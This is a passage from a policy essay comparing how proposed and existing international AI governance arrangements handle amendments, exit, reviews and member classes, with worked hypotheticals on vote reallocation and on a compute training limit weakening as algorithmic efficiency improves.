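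The two texts are almost reversed on amendments. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, a third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and every party must then accept it. If the Council recommends the proposal, any party that doesn't reject it within 90 days is counted as accepting it. This would prevent slow parliaments from holding up a change that nobody opposes, but a single objection would still defeat an amendment, even with 190 parties.

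Changes to voting procedures need an amendment too. The five permanent seats would therefore be even harder to remove than those in the Security Council. The website treaty would also apply a list of permanent members from 1945 to a new field. France would have a permanent seat, but the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, would have to win election to a seat.

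Under the MIRI agreement, an amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree to it. Other parties can suggest changes and attend reviews, but they have no vote. The two governments could therefore impose new duties on all the other members, or relax the training limit even if all of them objected. By contrast, Article 108 of the UN Charter requires 129 ratifications for an amendment.

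Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agreement is more flexible if fewer parties have to approve changes. That is true of changes that suit both Council members. But the United States and China each have a veto, and neither can be removed from the Council without its own consent. If they admitted a third member, it would also get a veto, so making the Council more representative would make the agreement harder to change.

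Some of the two countries' powers do not depend on their Council seats. The agreement names them as the states whose inspectors must approve every training run above 10²² operations. It also entitles both to all the technical body's information. If India joined the Council, it would need a separate amendment to acquire these rights.

### Leaving and reviewing the treaties

The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty and the MIRI agreement both have unlimited duration, and their exit rules are the same. As under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that time, it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment (Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It*). After leaving, it would remain subject to "protective actions", which under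 the MIRI agreement can include military strikes.

These conditions make sense if one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, but they leave smaller members with little bargaining power. A state that disliked an amendment adopted by the United States and China could not credibly threaten to leave, because it would lose its AI infrastructure and gain no freedom to build AI. The two Council members have less to fear from the same clause, since it is hard to see who would force either to comply.

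Under both treaties, the parties would hold a review conference every three years. The conference would have no power to amend the treaty, and if it failed, the existing text would continue. Article 109 and the IMF's quota reviews have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI may require more frequent reviews, but these would not change who can refuse amendments.

### What governments have set up

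In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report. No more than two may share a nationality or employer. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all UN members. The Assembly planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

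Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has a founding treaty, so the Assembly can redesign both by passing another resolution, with no ratification and no veto. The panel's first members must also leave or seek reappointment after three years, and in its 2027–28 session the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments called for both bodies. Among the designs covered here, these have the founding rules that are easiest to revise. But the two bodies only write reports and hold discussions, and cannot order a state to do anything, so governments have little reason to demand protection from them.

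On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The United States did not sign. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Arab48 (2026) reports that Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela also signed, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

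China presented the organization as an answer to the call of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the opening conference, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua did not report how the members will vote or amend the agreement, so its accounts don't show whether the founders have privileges that later members will lack. The founders have already chosen the host city and the first group of members. The first appointments and budgets could matter as much, as they did at the World Health Organization.

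The newest arrangement has only two members. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling these a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese statement uses the term AI for both. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI.

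The difference is harmless as long as both sides use SI to mean AI, as President Trump does. But a later American government could argue that the channel covers only systems smarter than people, which might exclude an ordinary AI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital's network.

The US and China have left the more important choices open. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology outlet, reported in September that they had not set a starting date for the channel, defined which incidents it covers, or settled what information each must share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Early agreements on such details could become a starting point for a larger body, much as the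 Dumbarton Oaks proposals did for the UN.

In November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges would be somewhat closer to the work of a technical agency. For now, either government can end the arrangement by no longer taking part, and no third country has a say.

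### The designs side by side

| Design | Votes | Classes | Amendment rule | Review | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | By equity, with 52% for the United States | Founders, later members, and outsiders in good standing | Two thirds of votes (his summary adds two thirds of founders) | New terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 | Unspecified |
| MIRI agreement | Consensus of the Executive Council | The United States and China, then all other parties | Consensus of the Council | Every three years | The text continues |
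| Website treaty | One vote per Council member | Five permanent Council seats and ten elected ones | No party objects | Every three years | The text continues |
| UN panel and Dialogue | States have no votes in the panel | 40 experts in the panel, all UN members in the Dialogue | A new Assembly resolution | 2027–28, with the Global Digital Compact | Panel members' terms end after three years |
| China's organization | Not in Xinhua's reports | 29 founding members | Not in Xinhua's reports | Not in Xinhua's reports | Not in Xinhua's reports |
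| US-China dialogue | None, so both must agree | Two members | Both governments agree | None in the September statements | Either can stop taking part |

Governments have so far made revision easy only where a body has no binding powers. Of the three designs with binding powers, the website treaty makes technical rules the easiest to change and everything else the hardest. The MIRI agreement and MacAskill's project would let the leading states make changes fairly quickly, provided the changes did not hurt those states.

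### First hypothetical: five members after ten years

Suppose five states set up an AI body and divide 100 votes by a formula based on how much computing capacity each opens to inspection. Important decisions, including any new distribution of votes, need two thirds of the votes. Ten years later, the capacity each state opens to inspection has changed. The table compares three rules: the founding votes stay fixed, the body recalculates them with the same formula, or they expire and each member gets an equal vote.

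| Member | Fixed at founding | Recalculated after ten years | Equal votes after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 28 | 20 |
| B | 25 | 32 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 8 | 20 |
| D | 12 | 22 | 20 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Smallest group that can block | A alone | A or B with any one other member | Any two members |

If the votes stay fixed, A can still block alone although B now contributes more. C keeps almost twice as many votes as the formula would give it, while D has little more than half of what the formula would give it.

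Now suppose the founders did not choose recalculation, and B proposes it shortly before the tenth year ends. If the founding votes continue by default, A refuses because recalculation would cut its votes from 40 to 28. The proposal fails because the others have only 60 votes between them.

If the founding votes are about to expire, A accepts the formula because it would get 28 votes, compared with 20 if votes were equal. B and D also do better under the formula. Together the three have 77 of the founding votes, enough to pass the proposal over the objections of C and E. Only the default differs between the two cases, since the preferences, the formula and the two-thirds rule are the same.

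But expiry does not guarantee that the members will adopt this formula. A could propose 36 votes for itself, 28 for B, 21 for D, 8 for E and 7 for C. B and D might agree, since each would get more than the default of 20 votes, and A would keep its power to block. The founders could prevent this by making the formula's result the default instead of equal votes. B and D would then lose votes under A's plan and have no reason to accept it. But A might refuse to join a body with such a rule, especially if it expected its contribution to shrink.

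### Second hypothetical: a training limit that stays the same

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. This decline could continue after states adopt the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Years after founding | Operations needed at founding to match a run at the limit | Limit that would be as strict as the original |
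|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

By the first review conference, after three years, a legal training run could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as many operations to train at the founding. The ban would be much weaker, even though its text had not changed. After a little more than four years, a model trained with only 10²² operations would have the abilities that the founders had tried to prohibit. Developers would need no approval for runs just below that level.

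The threefold figure is an average, and progress can be uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better algorithms, which would slow progress if states could enforce it. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, the limit would weaken by a factor of only 3.4 in three years, and developers would need more than eleven years to reach the prohibited abilities without approval.

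Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the limit from short-term pressure to relax it. It does when only one government wants to raise the limit, but it also stops one government from lowering the limit when algorithms improve. Suppose that after three years China wants to cut the limit to 3.7 × 10²² to restore its original strictness, and the United States refuses. The director-general could lower it for 30 days, but then it would return to 10²⁴. By refusing, the United States would get a ban 27 times weaker than the one it signed.

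The founders could change the default here too, by writing into the treaty that the limit falls by a factor of three each year unless the Council agrees to stop it. A government that wanted a weaker ban would then need the other government's consent. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the limit would become too strict, and either government could refuse to correct it. Founders who share MIRI's view of the danger would probably accept that risk, but governments that expect large benefits from AI might not.

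### Entry by date or by a reviewable threshold

The same arithmetic affects rules about classes of member. Suppose a treaty reserves some council seats for states with advanced AI. The founders could define such a state as one where a developer completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations before 1 January 2027. Or they could require the state to have current models at least as capable as those that 10²⁶ operations produced at that time, and have a technical body reassess every state each year.

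Suppose country X qualifies at the start, but its only advanced developer closes in 2028. Country Y trains its first advanced model at the start of 2030, using 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency triples each year, that model is about as capable as one that took 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations three years earlier.

| Entry rule | Country X in 2030 | Country Y in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations before 2027 | Keeps its seat | Can never qualify |
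| 10²⁶ operations, with no date | Keeps or loses its seat, depending on whether past runs count | Does not qualify, because it used too few operations |
| Ability, reassessed each year | Loses its seat | Qualifies |

Only the reassessed threshold adjusts as ability changes. Without the date, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would still exclude Y. But a fixed date, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, means that nobody can gain a seat by racing to build a more powerful model, and nobody has to decide how capable a model is.

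Even when a threshold can be revised, someone has to decide who meets it. In MacAskill's project, the members do. A country outside the project is in good standing if it has neither exceeded the training limit without permission nor attacked a member. The members can adjust the limit, but finding that a country qualifies takes a two-thirds vote, so the United States could block a favourable finding about a rival that had kept the rules. A technical body that applied published criteria would be less open to this, as long as no single member controlled its appointments.

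All three draft treaties list the states that hold the most powerful positions instead of using such a threshold: nine founders in MacAskill's project, two in the MIRI agreement, and the Security Council's five permanent members in the website treaty. A country that became a leading AI power in the 2030s could buy equity in MacAskill's project or win a two-year seat under the website treaty. To get the same status as the listed states, it would need an amendment that at least one of them could block.
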